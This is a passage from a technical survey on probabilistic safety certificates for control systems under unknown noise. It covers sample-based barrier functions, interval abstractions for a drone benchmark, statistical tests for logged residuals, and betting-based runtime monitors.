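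Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose a compromise that bounds how strongly the other agent can react. Suppose a new controller changes the car's input by at most δ at any step. They use Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian to compute a number β such that the pedestrian's path shifts by at most βδ. The engineer sets a safety margin based on how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths under the old controller, adds βδ to it, and only then deploys the new controller. The engineer then uses new recordings to replace the margin and repeats the process. This allows gradual improvement without a full model of the pedestrian, but the engineer still has to justify the Lipschitz constants and start with a margin that is already safe.

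Binny and Dixit also alternate between recording and redesign, but without adding a margin for the next reaction. In simulations with two and three agents, this raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other methods based on the same kind of statistical margin. They prove that the process converges if each round shrinks the difference between any two possible laws of behaviour. They also assume that a small change in the law, measured in Wasserstein distance, changes the safety margin only a little. This is doubtful because the margin is a quantile of the prediction errors, and moving a tiny amount of probability can shift a quantile a long way. The guarantee also covers only the law to which the process converges, not the rounds before convergence.

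When the other agent's possible actions are few and physically limited, the engineer should try the opponent model first, while still modeling the wind probabilistically. A certificate that holds against every permitted action needs no data on how people react. If no such certificate exists, the counterexamples show which actions cause the failures, and the engineer can look for evidence about those actions. For a collision avoidance system, the most useful evidence might be how often pilots climb when the other aircraft is climbing too.

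## Certificates computed from noise samples and recorded runs

An engineer with a log of disturbances usually fits a noise distribution to it and gives that distribution to the verifier. Newer methods compute the certificate directly from the recorded disturbances. The certificate states that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the loop is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The safety probability concerns future noise, as in an ordinary certificate, and the confidence accounts for the chance that the log is unrepresentative. If many engineers each collected a fresh log and followed the same procedure, at most a fraction δ of them would get a false certificate.

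### Fitting a barrier to sampled disturbances

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, study loops x' = f(x, d), where f is known and continuous and the disturbance d stays within a bounded set. The distribution of d is unknown, but the engineer has M samples from it. The theorems assume that the samples are i.i.d., that future disturbances are i.i.d., and that both follow the same distribution.

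Their first kind of barrier is a polynomial h that is positive only inside the safe set and satisfies

h(f(x, d)) ≥ γh(x)

in every safe state x, for a constant γ between 0 and 1. A loop that starts where h is positive then stays there. Imposing this condition for every possible d would give a worst-case proof, but Wu and colleagues impose it only for the M sampled values. A solver chooses the coefficients of h to make its average over the safe set as large as possible, and the region where h is positive becomes the certified set.

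A future disturbance may violate the condition even though every sample satisfied it. Two theorems bound how often this happens. One uses the VC dimension, the largest number of disturbances that a family of barriers can split into passes and fails in every possible way. The other uses the scenario approach, in which at most m of the samples determine the solution of a convex optimisation problem with m unknown coefficients, so the solution seldom fails on a new sample.

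The VC bound holds only for a state that the engineer picks before seeing the samples. Samples that give a misleading result at one state may not do so at another, and a run visits states that nobody picked in advance. The scenario bound covers all states at once, so it extends to runs of several steps.

The second kind of barrier is the usual stochastic one, whose expected value may rise by at most λ per step. The solver replaces the unknown expectation with the average over the samples plus an allowance τ. The proof that τ is large enough uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a family of functions can match random plus and minus signs.

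In the table, v is the VC dimension, U limits the length of the coefficient vector, and R limits the length of the vector of terms that the coefficients multiply. The last column applies the formulas to the study's first example, with 15 coefficients, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001, U = 8 and τ = 0.01.

| Bound | Samples needed | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + v ln(40/ε)) | One step, from a state fixed in advance, with probability 1 − ε | 66,353 |
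| Scenario | (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m) | k steps, from anywhere in the certified set, with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ | 4,382 |
| Rademacher | (U²/τ²)(2R + √(2 ln(1/δ)))² | One step, from a state fixed in advance, with probability 1 − λ − h(x) | Over 20 million |

That example is a two-variable system whose noise multiplies the state. A worst-case barrier of degree 8 certified 45% of the safe set, and those of degree 4 and 6 certified none of it. The scenario method with degree 4 certified 65% of the safe set at ε = 0.01. A loop that starts in this certified region stays in it for five steps with probability at least 0.9509, at 99.9% confidence.

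Over 100 steps instead of five, the same formula gives only 37%. Raising that to 99% requires ε of about 0.0001 and some 440,000 samples, each of which adds a constraint to the optimisation. Increasing the number of samples from 877 to 4,382 already raised the solver's time from 25 seconds to 453.

The stochastic barrier needs only one constraint for all the samples together, so the solver finishes in about a second. At degree 8, it gave λ = 0.0107, compared with 0.0007 when computed from the true noise distribution, a difference of exactly τ. If the result extended to many steps, τ would be added at each step and would use up the whole guarantee within 100 steps. Halving τ requires four times as many samples.

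Across ten examples with up to six state variables, the scenario method found a certified set in seven and the worst-case method in three. In a jet engine model with strong uniform noise, the scenario method found no certified set even at ε = 0.99. All ten systems are polynomial, and none has a neural controller. The theorems would cover a neural controller, since a network can be part of f, but the solver could not handle it.

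### Correlated noise after the certificate is computed

The scenario theorem assumes that future disturbances are independent of each other, but its proof also yields a safety bound without that assumption. The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a fresh disturbance satisfies the condition in every safe state at once. Call such a disturbance harmless. The loop stays in the certified set for k steps if all k disturbances are harmless, and by the union bound this has probability at least 1 − kε, however the disturbances depend on each other. For five steps at ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.95, compared with 0.951 under independence.

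Future disturbances therefore only need to be independent of the log and each follow the same law. They may depend on each other, though the samples in the log must still be mutually independent. The stochastic barrier is not protected against dependence between future disturbances, because its condition concerns an average, and a lasting gust changes that average conditional on the past (see "Independence between time steps").

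### Testing a finished certificate on fresh samples

Testing a barrier on the same samples used to choose it gives too favourable a result, because the solver fits the barrier to those samples. The three bounds above correct for this. Wu and colleagues point out that several earlier data-driven methods apply Chebyshev's inequality as if the barrier had been fixed beforehand, which they say needs further justification.

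An alternative is to finish the certificate before testing it on fresh disturbance samples. For each sample, a verifier checks whether the condition holds in all safe states. If the probability of a harmful disturbance were above ε, then M fresh samples would all pass with probability below (1 − ε)ᴹ. At ε = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, 688 samples are enough. The required sample size does not depend on how many coefficients the certificate has, so the test also works for a neural certificate with thousands of weights.

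In the example loop with its limit at 3, the state cannot reach the limit while every disturbance is at most 0.6 in size. If none of 3,200 independent samples exceeds 0.6, then with 99.9% confidence a disturbance exceeds 0.6 with probability at most 0.216%, and the loop fails within 100 steps with probability at most 21.6%. This bound is weaker than the 11.1% from the quadratic barrier, but it needs no assumption about the mean, variance or tails. About 69,000 samples, again with none above 0.6, would lower it to 1%.

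It also responds correctly to heavy tails. Under the Student-t law with 3 degrees of freedom and standard deviation 0.1, about six of the 3,200 samples would exceed 0.6. The engineer would see them and have to report a higher failure probability.

### Transition probabilities from counts

In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) use noise samples to build a finite model of a linear system with additive noise w. They divide the state space into cells and design the controller together with the model. In each cell, the controller can choose an input that would take the system exactly to the centre d of another cell if there were no noise. With noise, the next state is d + w, wherever in the cell the system started.

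This makes the samples reusable. Adding each of N recorded disturbances to d gives N possible next states, and the engineer counts how many fall in each cell. Dividing a count by N would estimate the transition probability. Badings and colleagues compute an interval instead. If all but n of the samples fall in a cell, the lower end p solves

Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(N, i)(1 − p)ⁱ pᴺ⁻ⁱ = β/(2N),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of N samples. At this p, a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability β/(2N). A similar equation gives the upper end, and the interval contains the true probability with confidence 1 − β. For N = 3,200 and β = 0.01, if every sample lands in the cell, the probability is at least 99.58%. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how close the count is to its maximum, gives only 97.1%.

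A model checker then finds the controller with the best guarantee when every transition probability takes its worst value within its interval.

This procedure can miss rare gusts. If no sample lands in a cell, the theorem's upper limit on the cell's probability is 0.42% in the same setting, but Badings and colleagues set the probability to zero. The model may then omit an obstacle that only an unusually strong gust could push the system into.

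If the dynamics are also unknown, the engineer can learn a similar interval model from noisy records of state, input and next state. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) does this using an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant.

### The drone benchmark

Badings and colleagues mainly test their method on a simulated drone that has to reach a goal within 64 steps without hitting an obstacle. The drone's state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity, and the model has 25,515 cells. They required a success probability of at least 0.75 and doubled the number of samples until the model guaranteed it, which took 3,200 samples. With weak turbulence, the controller steered the drone along a short, narrow path, and with strong turbulence, along a longer and safer one.

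They also built a naive model that uses the estimated probabilities without intervals. In 10,000 simulated runs for each sample size, its controller succeeded much less often than the model guaranteed, while the interval model's guarantee held. The naive model fails because it treats estimates from few samples as exact. Optimisation makes the error worse because the controller tends to choose actions whose probability of success was overestimated by chance.

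However, the 0.75 has no overall confidence level. The drone test uses β = 0.01 for each interval, and the overall theorem adds up the error probabilities of all distinct intervals. With thousands of intervals, the sum is far above 1. Because an interval's width depends on β only through its logarithm, roughly two and a half times as many samples would give similar intervals with 95% overall confidence. The same study's test of a satellite docking with another does have 95% overall confidence. With 3,200 samples, the certified success probability was 0.56, and the simulated success rate was 0.74.

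The drone's noise comes from a Dryden gust generator, whose gusts last for several time steps, but the finite model has no variable for the current gust. The sampling itself seems sound. Badings's script for the 2022 conference version of the study, *createTurbulenceSamples.py*, generates 100,000 samples and takes each from the end of a separate stretch of 1,000 time steps, which makes them practically independent.

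A drone in flight meets consecutive gusts rather than gusts 1,000 steps apart. If the script's height of 20 and airspeed of 25 are in metres and metres per second, the standard low-altitude formulas give a correlation of about 0.8 between one step and the next. The published control algorithm generates each next state with a fresh draw from the one-step noise distribution. If the simulated runs followed it, they also lacked this correlation, and their agreement with the guarantee is not evidence that it holds when gusts persist across steps. The failure of the naive model is likewise evidence about small samples, not about correlated gusts. Badings and colleagues explicitly assume i.i.d. noise. They call a fixed noise distribution a questionable assumption in practice and leave open how far the guarantee holds if the distribution changes.

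### Effective sample size

Most logs contain consecutive disturbances, which partly repeat each other and so carry less information than the same number of independent samples. The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would estimate a quantity as well as the logged ones do.

For the mean of autoregressive noise with correlation r between neighbours, n consecutive samples are worth about

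n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. At r = 0.95, this divides n by 39, so 3,200 samples are worth 82.

The number differs for other quantities. To estimate how often a gust exceeds some level, the engineer replaces each sample with a 1 if it exceeds the level and a 0 if not. The number then depends on how long the ones persist. A Gaussian gust that has just passed a high level soon falls below it again, even though the wind stays stronger than average for much longer.

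| Quantity to estimate, r = 0.95 | Effective size of 3,200 consecutive samples |
|---|---|
| Mean | 82 |
| Variance | 164 |
| Probability of exceeding 2 standard deviations | About 220 |
| Probability of exceeding 3 standard deviations | About 410 |

These figures assume Gaussian autoregressive noise. If large disturbances come in bursts of five equal ones, the log estimates their frequency only as well as a fifth as many independent samples would, however high the level. If they come only in storms, a log from one calm afternoon contains no information about them, even if its effective sample size for estimating the mean is in the thousands.

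The effective sample size is a useful warning, but an engineer cannot substitute it into the formulas above, because their proofs assume independent samples. One rigorous option is to discard most of the log and keep only widely spaced samples. If the noise is Gaussian and autoregressive with r = 0.95, samples 200 steps apart have a correlation of 0.00004. The joint distribution of 4,382 such samples is within a total variation distance of 0.0012 of that of independent samples, so the confidence is still at least 99.7%, compared with 99.9% under independence. Collecting the 4,382 samples takes about a day of flying at ten steps a second. The engineer also has to know how fast the correlation fades, which is covered in "Testing independence, stationarity and tails in logged data".

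### Whole runs as samples

Another solution is to count each run as one sample. The engineer runs the finished loop n times and records only whether each run failed. Gusts can then last for any length of time within a run. If the runs are independent, follow the same distribution as future runs and all succeed, the failure probability is at most 1 − δ^(1/n) with confidence 1 − δ.

Counting each run as a single sample does not always weaken the bound. The 3,200 disturbances used above for the example loop would fill 32 runs of 100 steps. If none of these runs fails, the failure probability is at most 19.4% with 99.9% confidence. The test on single disturbances gives the same figure if future disturbances are independent, and 21.6% if they are not.

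The engineer can reuse single disturbances for a new controller, whereas runs recorded under the old controller provide little information about the new one. As a compromise, the engineer can record whole disturbance sequences and replay each through the model with the new controller. This preserves how gusts depend on earlier ones, but it requires an accurate model and disturbances that do not react to the controller.

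Conformal prediction gives each run a score instead of a verdict. For the example loop, the score could be the largest |x| that the run reaches. Given n recorded scores sorted from smallest to largest, let q be the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The score of a new run is then at most q with probability at least 1 − α. The proof is the ranking argument behind Feldman and colleagues' flight-test monitor, and it needs only exchangeability, which means that reordering the runs, including the new one, does not change their joint distribution.

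The rank has to be no larger than n, so the engineer needs at least 1/α − 1 runs. This is fewer than a statement with separate confidence requires:

| Permitted failure probability | Conformal guarantee | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 runs | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.068% | 1,470 | 4,404 | About 10,200 |
| 0.0001% | About 1 million | About 3 million | About 6.9 million |

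The conformal guarantee needs fewer runs because it is weaker. Its probability averages over the recorded runs as well as the new one. With the minimum number of independent runs, q is the largest recorded score, and for about 37% of such sets of runs, the true probability that a new score exceeds q is higher than α. An engineer who relies on one set of recorded runs to fly a fleet for years needs a guarantee from one of the last two columns.

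Certifying a very small failure probability from noise samples or recorded runs takes a huge number of them. A certificate that assumes a known distribution can use a formula to prove a failure probability of one in a million, but it then relies on the tail of that distribution being accurate.

Exchangeability also fails easily, for example when recorded runs share the same weather. Suppose an engineer records 300 flights, 30 on each of ten days, and one day in twenty is gusty. Flights on the same day share the weather, so the log contains only ten samples of it. There is a 60% probability that none of the ten days is gusty, in which case the limit q describes only calm weather. Recording one flight on each of 300 days would include 15 gusty days on average.

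### Runs under changed noise

If the distribution of future runs differs from that of the recorded runs by a total variation distance D, the conformal failure probability rises from α to at most α + D. This bound is usually too weak to help. In the example loop, raising the standard deviation of the noise by 10% makes D about 0.50 for a run of 100 steps.

A margin on the score works much better. The example loop is linear and starts at 0, so making every disturbance 10% larger makes every score 10% larger. Raising the limit q by 10% therefore restores the original guarantee exactly. In a nonlinear loop, a Lipschitz constant can bound how much the score changes when the disturbances change.

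*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* uses a filter with a margin of this kind in its racing-car test, but reports the improvement from the whole filter, not from the margin alone. A sharper test would keep the filter fixed, increase the mismatch between the modelled and true noise in steps, and record the mismatch at which the failure rate first exceeds the permitted rate.

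## Testing independence, stationarity and tails in logged data

An engineer with a log of residuals can test most assumptions about the noise before relying on a certificate. The residuals should come from runs not used to fit the model, because fitting makes residuals look smaller than they will be in use. Independence should be tested first, because most of the other tests assume independent samples, and correlation in the log can make them pass or fail for the wrong reason.

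| Assumption | Test | What the test itself assumes | What a pass leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Autocorrelation, Ljung–Box | Finite variance | Dependence without correlation |
| Stationarity | KPSS, unit-root and change-point tests | Correlation that fades quickly, or none | Changes slower than the log is long |
| Noise unaffected by the state | Regression of squared residuals on the state | Independent residuals without very heavy tails | Effects in states outside the log |
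| Tails | Hill estimator, generalised Pareto fit | Independent extremes | A different tail beyond the largest sample |

### Correlation between residuals

The sample autocorrelation at lag k compares each residual with the one k steps later:

ρ̂ₖ = Σ (dₜ − d̄)(dₜ₊ₖ − d̄) / Σ (dₜ − d̄)²,

where d̄ is the mean of the n residuals. Dufour (2008) gives its variance for independent residuals as (n − k)/(n(n + 2)), just under 1/n. About 95% of the values should therefore lie within ±1.96/√n, which is ±0.062 for 1,000 residuals. A plot of 300 lags will have about 15 values outside the band by chance.

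The Ljung–Box statistic combines the first m lags into one number. Ljung and Box (1977), in *On a Measure of Lack of Fit in Time Series Models*, studied

Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ρ̂ₖ²/(n − k).

Each term is a squared autocorrelation divided by its variance, so for independent residuals Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. With m = 10, the test rejects independence at the 5% level if Q exceeds 18.3. If the residuals come from a fitted autoregressive model, the usual correction is to subtract the number of fitted coefficients from the degrees of freedom, as Weisstein notes in *Ljung-Box Test*.

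Including more lags in the test can make a short-lived correlation harder to detect. For autoregressive noise with r = 0.1 and 1,000 residuals, the test detects the correlation about 89% of the time with one lag, 54% with ten and 18% with a hundred.

Passing the independence test limits the correlation but doesn't show that it is zero. If 1,000 residuals from the example loop give ρ̂₁ = 0, the true correlation could still be 0.062. The state would then be beyond 0.75 late in the run 2.7 times as often as the certificate assumes. Keeping this error below 10% requires about 120,000 residuals. With a very long log, however, the test rejects independence over correlations too small to matter. Using the upper end of the confidence interval for r in the certificate is therefore better than relying on the test's pass or fail result.

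Real flight data often fail tests of independence. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, fitted an aerodynamic model to a fixed-wing drone that a neural network would later fly, and plotted the autocorrelation of the model's residuals up to lag 300. Most of the force and moment coefficients had uncorrelated residuals, but lift and drag did not, even though the model fitted lift best. Van Hamersveld and colleagues suspect that their simplified thrust model caused the correlation. They judged the fit good enough for training, during which they varied the aircraft's parameters by up to 30%. Their judgment is reasonable for a controller tested in flight, but a certificate that assumed independent residuals would be unsound.

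Correlated residuals also make the model itself look more accurate than it is. Morelli and Klein (1997), in *Accuracy of Aerodynamic Model Parameters Estimated from Flight Test Data*, analysed five repeats of one manoeuvre by an F-18 research aircraft, recorded 50 times a second. They estimated nine parameters from each repeat and compared the scatter of the estimates with the standard error calculated by assuming white residuals. The scatter was 1.4 to 10.8 times the standard error. When they accounted for the measured autocorrelation of the residuals, the ratio fell to between 0.63 and 1.26. An engineer who bounds the error in f using the formula for white residuals may therefore set the bounds ten times too tight.

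Huang, Zhu and Kopsaftopoulos (2026), in *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis*, applied the Ljung–Box statistic, Q, to 18 outdoor flights of a hexacopter with clipped propellers. Their models of its acceleration and rotation signals, sampled 1,000 times a second, used between 27 and 62 past values. A certificate that included these past values in its augmented state would need 27 to 62 extra variables for each signal. The model for the damaged motor generally gave the lowest Q, but Huang and colleagues found it hard to set one threshold that worked for every motor and damage level.

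### Uncorrelated residuals that are still dependent

Autocorrelation measures only whether one residual helps to predict the value of another, so it misses cases where one residual predicts the size of the next but not its direction. The calm and gusty spells from "Noise whose law changes over time", with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, are an example. Within a spell the disturbances are independent, so their autocorrelation is zero at every lag, but the squares of consecutive disturbances have a correlation of 0.24. This dependence matters because a gusty spell can break the barrier condition for many steps in a row.

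To detect a variance that depends on the past, MathWorks' *Ljung-Box Q-Test* recommends running the same test on the squared residuals. *Statistical characterization and time-series modeling of seismic noise* (2020) says the data must first be free of ordinary correlation. The engineer removes this correlation by fitting an autoregressive model to the residuals, a step called whitening, and then tests what remains. If the whitened residuals pass, the result supports a certificate on the augmented state, not the original one. For heavy-tailed noise, absolute values are safer than squares. For example, the squares of Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom have infinite variance, which invalidates the test's chi-squared threshold.

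Clustering also raises the ordinary test's false-alarm rate. In a long log of these calm and gusty spells, ρ̂₁ falls outside the band about 24% of the time instead of 5%, even though the true correlation is zero.

### Stationarity

A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only if the data strongly contradict it, so when the data are uninformative, the result depends on which hypothesis was chosen as the null. In a unit-root test, the null is that the series behaves like a random walk, in which the effect of each shock never fades. The simplest version, the Dickey–Fuller test, regresses the change dₜ − dₜ₋₁ on dₜ₋₁. The slope is 0 for a random walk and −1 for independent residuals. The test rejects a random walk at the 5% level if the slope is more than about 2.9 standard errors below zero. For gusts with r = 0.95, the slope is typically 1.6 standard errors below zero after 100 steps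 and 5.1 after 1,000. At ten steps a second, a ten-second log is therefore usually too short to distinguish a lasting gust from a wind that drifts without limit.

The KPSS test, named after the initials of its four inventors, takes stationarity as its null. Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt (1991), in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity*, and their co-author Yongcheol Shin designed it because a failure to reject a unit root may only mean that the data say little. Let Sₜ be the sum of the first t deviations from the mean. The statistic is

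η = Σ Sₜ² / (n²s²),

where s² estimates the long-run variance. If the level of the residuals drifts, deviations of the same sign pile up and Sₜ grows large. The average of η is about 0.17 for a long stationary series, and the test rejects at the 5% level above 0.463.

Using both tests is better than using either alone. If the unit-root test rejects and KPSS does not, the log supports a stable level. If neither rejects, the log is too short to decide. If both reject, the level may have jumped, or the correlation may fade too slowly for either test. Simulations in *Unit Root Tests and the Burden of Proof* (Amano and van Norden, 1992) suggest that combining the two kinds of test reduces wrong conclusions.

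Both tests check the level of the residuals and are almost insensitive to their spread. If the standard deviation triples halfway through a log while the mean stays at zero, the unit-root test still rejects a random walk and the average of η stays at 0.17. The log passes both tests even though the noise in its second half would invalidate the certificate.

A change-point test on the squares fills this gap. Carla Inclán and George Tiao proposed one in 1994 for independent Gaussian data with mean zero. It compares the share of the total sum of squares reached by step k with the share of time elapsed,

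Dₖ = (d₁² + … + dₖ²)/(d₁² + … + dₙ²) − k/n,

and rejects a constant variance at the 5% level if √(n/2) times the largest |Dₖ| exceeds 1.36. The step where |Dₖ| is largest estimates when the change happened. Suppose the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.12 halfway through a log. The statistic is then typically about 2.0 for 1,000 residuals, and the test usually detects the change. For 200 residuals it is about 0.9, and the test usually misses it.

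This test is useless for wind data unless the data are whitened first. It rejects almost every time on gusts with r = 0.95, even when their variance is constant, because a few long gusts make the sums of squares uneven.

### Dependence on the state

Two regressions are useful here. The first, of the residual on the state, can reveal errors in the model. In "Model error treated as random noise", a worn motor added 0.1x to the residual and barely changed the histogram. In a regression on 1,000 residuals, that slope of 0.1 is about seven standard errors from zero. A lasting gust also produces a slope, so the engineer should check the autocorrelation before attributing the slope to the motor.

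The second regression looks for noise whose spread depends on the state. The engineer fits

d² = a + bx² + error

and computes nR², where R² is the fraction of the variance of d² that the fit explains. If the spread doesn't depend on x², this number roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The test is a variant of one that Trevor Breusch and Adrian Pagan published in 1979. For the example loop with multiplicative noise kzx, the coefficient b is an estimate of k². The same regression with u² in place of x² tests for dependence on the control, but when u is always −0.2x the two can't be separated.

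The range of states a log covers matters more than its length. At k = 0.3, a few hundred residuals from normal running are enough to detect the dependence, but the same test needs about 470,000 residuals if the log contains only states within 0.05 of the centre.

### Estimating the tail

A normality test is a poor way to check tails. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports residuals that comfortably passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test but failed three other normality tests. *Multivariate Normality test for colored data* (2022) found that normality tests also perform much worse when whitening leaves some correlation in the data.

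The Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill introduced in 1975, assumes that the tail is a power law and estimates its exponent α. Sort the absolute residuals from the largest, X₁, downwards and choose a number k of extremes. Then

1/α̂ = (1/k) Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ ln(Xⱼ/Xₖ₊₁).

A heavy tail places the extremes far above Xₖ₊₁ and gives a small α̂. The standard error is about α/√k if the power law holds. But the estimator returns an exponent for light-tailed data too, as *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) warns, so a single value proves nothing. The engineer should watch how α̂ changes with k. These are typical values for 3,200 independent residuals:

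| Noise law | α̂ from the 100 largest | α̂ from the 20 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Gaussian | 6.9 | 9.9 |

The Student-t values settle near the true exponent of 3, while the Gaussian ones keep rising. With 20 extremes the estimates are noisy, and the pattern can be hard to see on a plot. *How to Make a Hill Plot* (Drees, de Haan and Resnick, 2000) shows that plotting the estimates differently is more revealing unless the data follow an exact power law.

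A generalised Pareto fit doesn't assume a heavy tail in advance. It builds on a result of Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, that for most common distributions the excess over a high threshold u approximately satisfies

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets the kind of tail. A negative ξ means that the noise has a maximum, zero means that the tail decays exponentially, and a positive ξ means that the tail is heavy (*Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions*, 2026). For positive ξ, the tail exponent is 1/ξ, so noise with ξ of ½ or more has infinite variance and a quadratic barrier gives no guarantee.

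The fit requires independent excesses, but large values tend to cluster, as *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023) points out. A common solution is to keep only the largest value from each cluster. The threshold must be high enough for the Pareto law to apply, but low enough to leave enough excesses for stable estimates. A roughly constant ξ across a range of thresholds suggests that the Pareto law applies there.

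Even a good fit leaves the probability of rare events very uncertain. Suppose 3,200 independent residuals follow the Student-t law of the example loop. The 100 largest exceed about 0.22, and a typical fit gives ξ = 0.33 with a standard error of 0.13. The 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.59, so the log isn't enough to establish that the variance is finite. That would take about 250 excesses. If we hold the average excess fixed, the probability of a single disturbance above 3 ranges from 2 in 100 million to 8 in 100,000 over that interval. The true value is 1.6 in 100,000. *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011) describes this extrapolation beyond the data as standard practice. A certificate should use the upper end of the probability range, not the best estimate.

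### Events and conditions missing from the log

Sometimes the engineer only needs to know that disturbances above a certain level are rare. If n independent samples contain none, the 95% upper bound on their probability is about 3/n. Ruling out a per-step probability above 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 samples with no such disturbance. If the engineer again keeps only one residual in every 200 to make the samples nearly independent, collecting them at ten steps a second takes 69 days of flying.

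A log from one vehicle, however long, can't show how constant offsets vary across a fleet. That requires logs from many vehicles.

Logged data also depend on the controller that was running. Under the example loop's controller, with independent noise, the state is more than 0.5 from the centre at 0.27% of steps. Under a gentler controller, u = −0.1x, it would be that far out at 2.9% of steps, but the old log has few residuals from that region.

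The vehicle also changes. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) made 247 flights with a quadrotor whose propeller blades they damaged step by step. They measured the correlation between consecutive readings of rotor speed. A randomly chosen correlation from flights with 15% blade damage was higher than one from an undamaged flight with probability 0.76. With 10% damage the probability was 0.59, and the flight path still looked almost normal. Logs from a new vehicle may therefore be unrepresentative of a worn one well before a pilot notices anything.

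### Testing the expected decrease directly

What the proof needs is that the expected-decrease condition holds given the past, and a log of states allows a direct test of that. For a barrier function B with an allowed rise of c per step, compute at each logged step

Gₜ = B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ) − c.

The condition requires the average of Gₜ, given the history up to step t, to be at most zero. For a reach-avoid supermartingale V with margin ε, the term −c becomes +ε. Giacobbe and colleagues use the same comparison between observed and permitted change to monitor certificates in operation, where the test must remain valid however often someone checks the result.

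The engineer has to group steps by what was known before each step, such as the current state, the last residual or the direction of the last move, and average Gₜ within each group. Averaging over the whole log is not enough, because the changes in B add up to its last value minus its first, so in any loop that has settled they average almost zero, whatever the noise.

The autoregressive example shows how much the choice of group matters. Here B is x²/9, c is 0.0011, and both logs have the same Gaussian histogram of disturbances, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

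| Steps included | Average change in B, independent noise | Average change in B, r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Present state close to 0 | +0.0011 | +0.0003 |
| Last move was away from 0 | −0.0004 | +0.0023 |

Grouping by the present state alone makes the correlated log look safer than the independent one, but the last row shows a violation after outward moves. If the noise is independent, the controller pulls the state back on average after such a move, but a lasting gust keeps pushing the state outward, and B rises at twice the permitted rate. About half of all steps follow an outward move, so a log of 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes at ten steps a second, should show the violation clearly.

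An engineer can treat a group's average as significantly positive, and reject the condition, if it is more than 1.64 times its standard error. The ordinary formula for the standard error works even when the disturbances are correlated, because if the condition holds, the average of Gₜ at each step is not positive, whatever happened at earlier steps. The engineer must fix the groups before looking at the outcomes, and needs a stricter threshold for testing twenty groups than for testing one.

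This test covers errors in both the model and the noise distribution, because it uses measured states rather than evaluating f. It also works for a neural certificate, because the certificate only has to be evaluated at the logged states. The test can pass even when independence fails, if the certificate has enough margin to offset the correlation.

Passing these tests supports the assumptions only for the groups tested and the controller used in the logged flights. Rare jumps remain a problem because the barrier's allowance may exist mainly to cover jumps that the log doesn't contain. Capping B at 1 helps, since one unseen jump can then raise B by at most 1. If none of 10,000 independent disturbances exceeds a level chosen in advance, jumps above that level could still have a probability of 0.0003 per step and add 3 percentage points to the failure bound over 100 steps. If none of 300,000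 exceeds it, such jumps could add 0.1 percentage points.

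## Monitoring a certificate during operation

Tests on logged data cover only conditions that occurred before deployment, so a monitor continues the check while the machine runs. It computes the certificate's value in each new state and raises an alarm when the changes contradict the expected-decrease condition.

Monitoring a certificate is easy for a system without random disturbances, because the certificate has to fall at every step and a single rise disproves it. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes how to check such a certificate ahead of time, over the region that the system may enter next. Under random disturbances, even a valid certificate sometimes rises by chance. In the example loop at x = 0, the barrier x²/9 rises by more than its permitted average increase in 32% of steps, even if every assumption about the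 noise is right. The monitor therefore has to accumulate evidence over many steps. Because it checks the evidence after every step, an ordinary 5% test would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

### Betting against the certificate

Giacobbe and colleagues solve both problems with a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the certificate will rise by more than it should. For a reach-avoid supermartingale V with margin ε, each round has five steps:

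1. Before the next state is known, the monitor chooses a number b that limits how far V can fall in one step. V is never negative, so b = V(x) works.
2. It also chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, using anything it has observed so far.
3. After the step, it computes the score W = (V(x') − V(x) + ε)/b, which is at least −1.
4. It multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW.
5. It raises an alarm if its wealth has reached 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

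If the expected-decrease condition holds, the expected value of W given the past is at most zero. Because the stake is fixed before each step, the expected next wealth is no larger than the present wealth. Wealth also never goes negative, because λW is at least −1. Wealth is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This bound on the false alarm probability holds for every staking rule and however long the monitor runs, although a poor staking rule delays detection.

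A certificate may also be valid at first and fail later. Giacobbe and colleagues handle this case by imagining that the wealth is frozen just before the first step where the condition fails. The frozen wealth is still a supermartingale, so the probability of an alarm before any violation is at most δ.

### A robot on a hill

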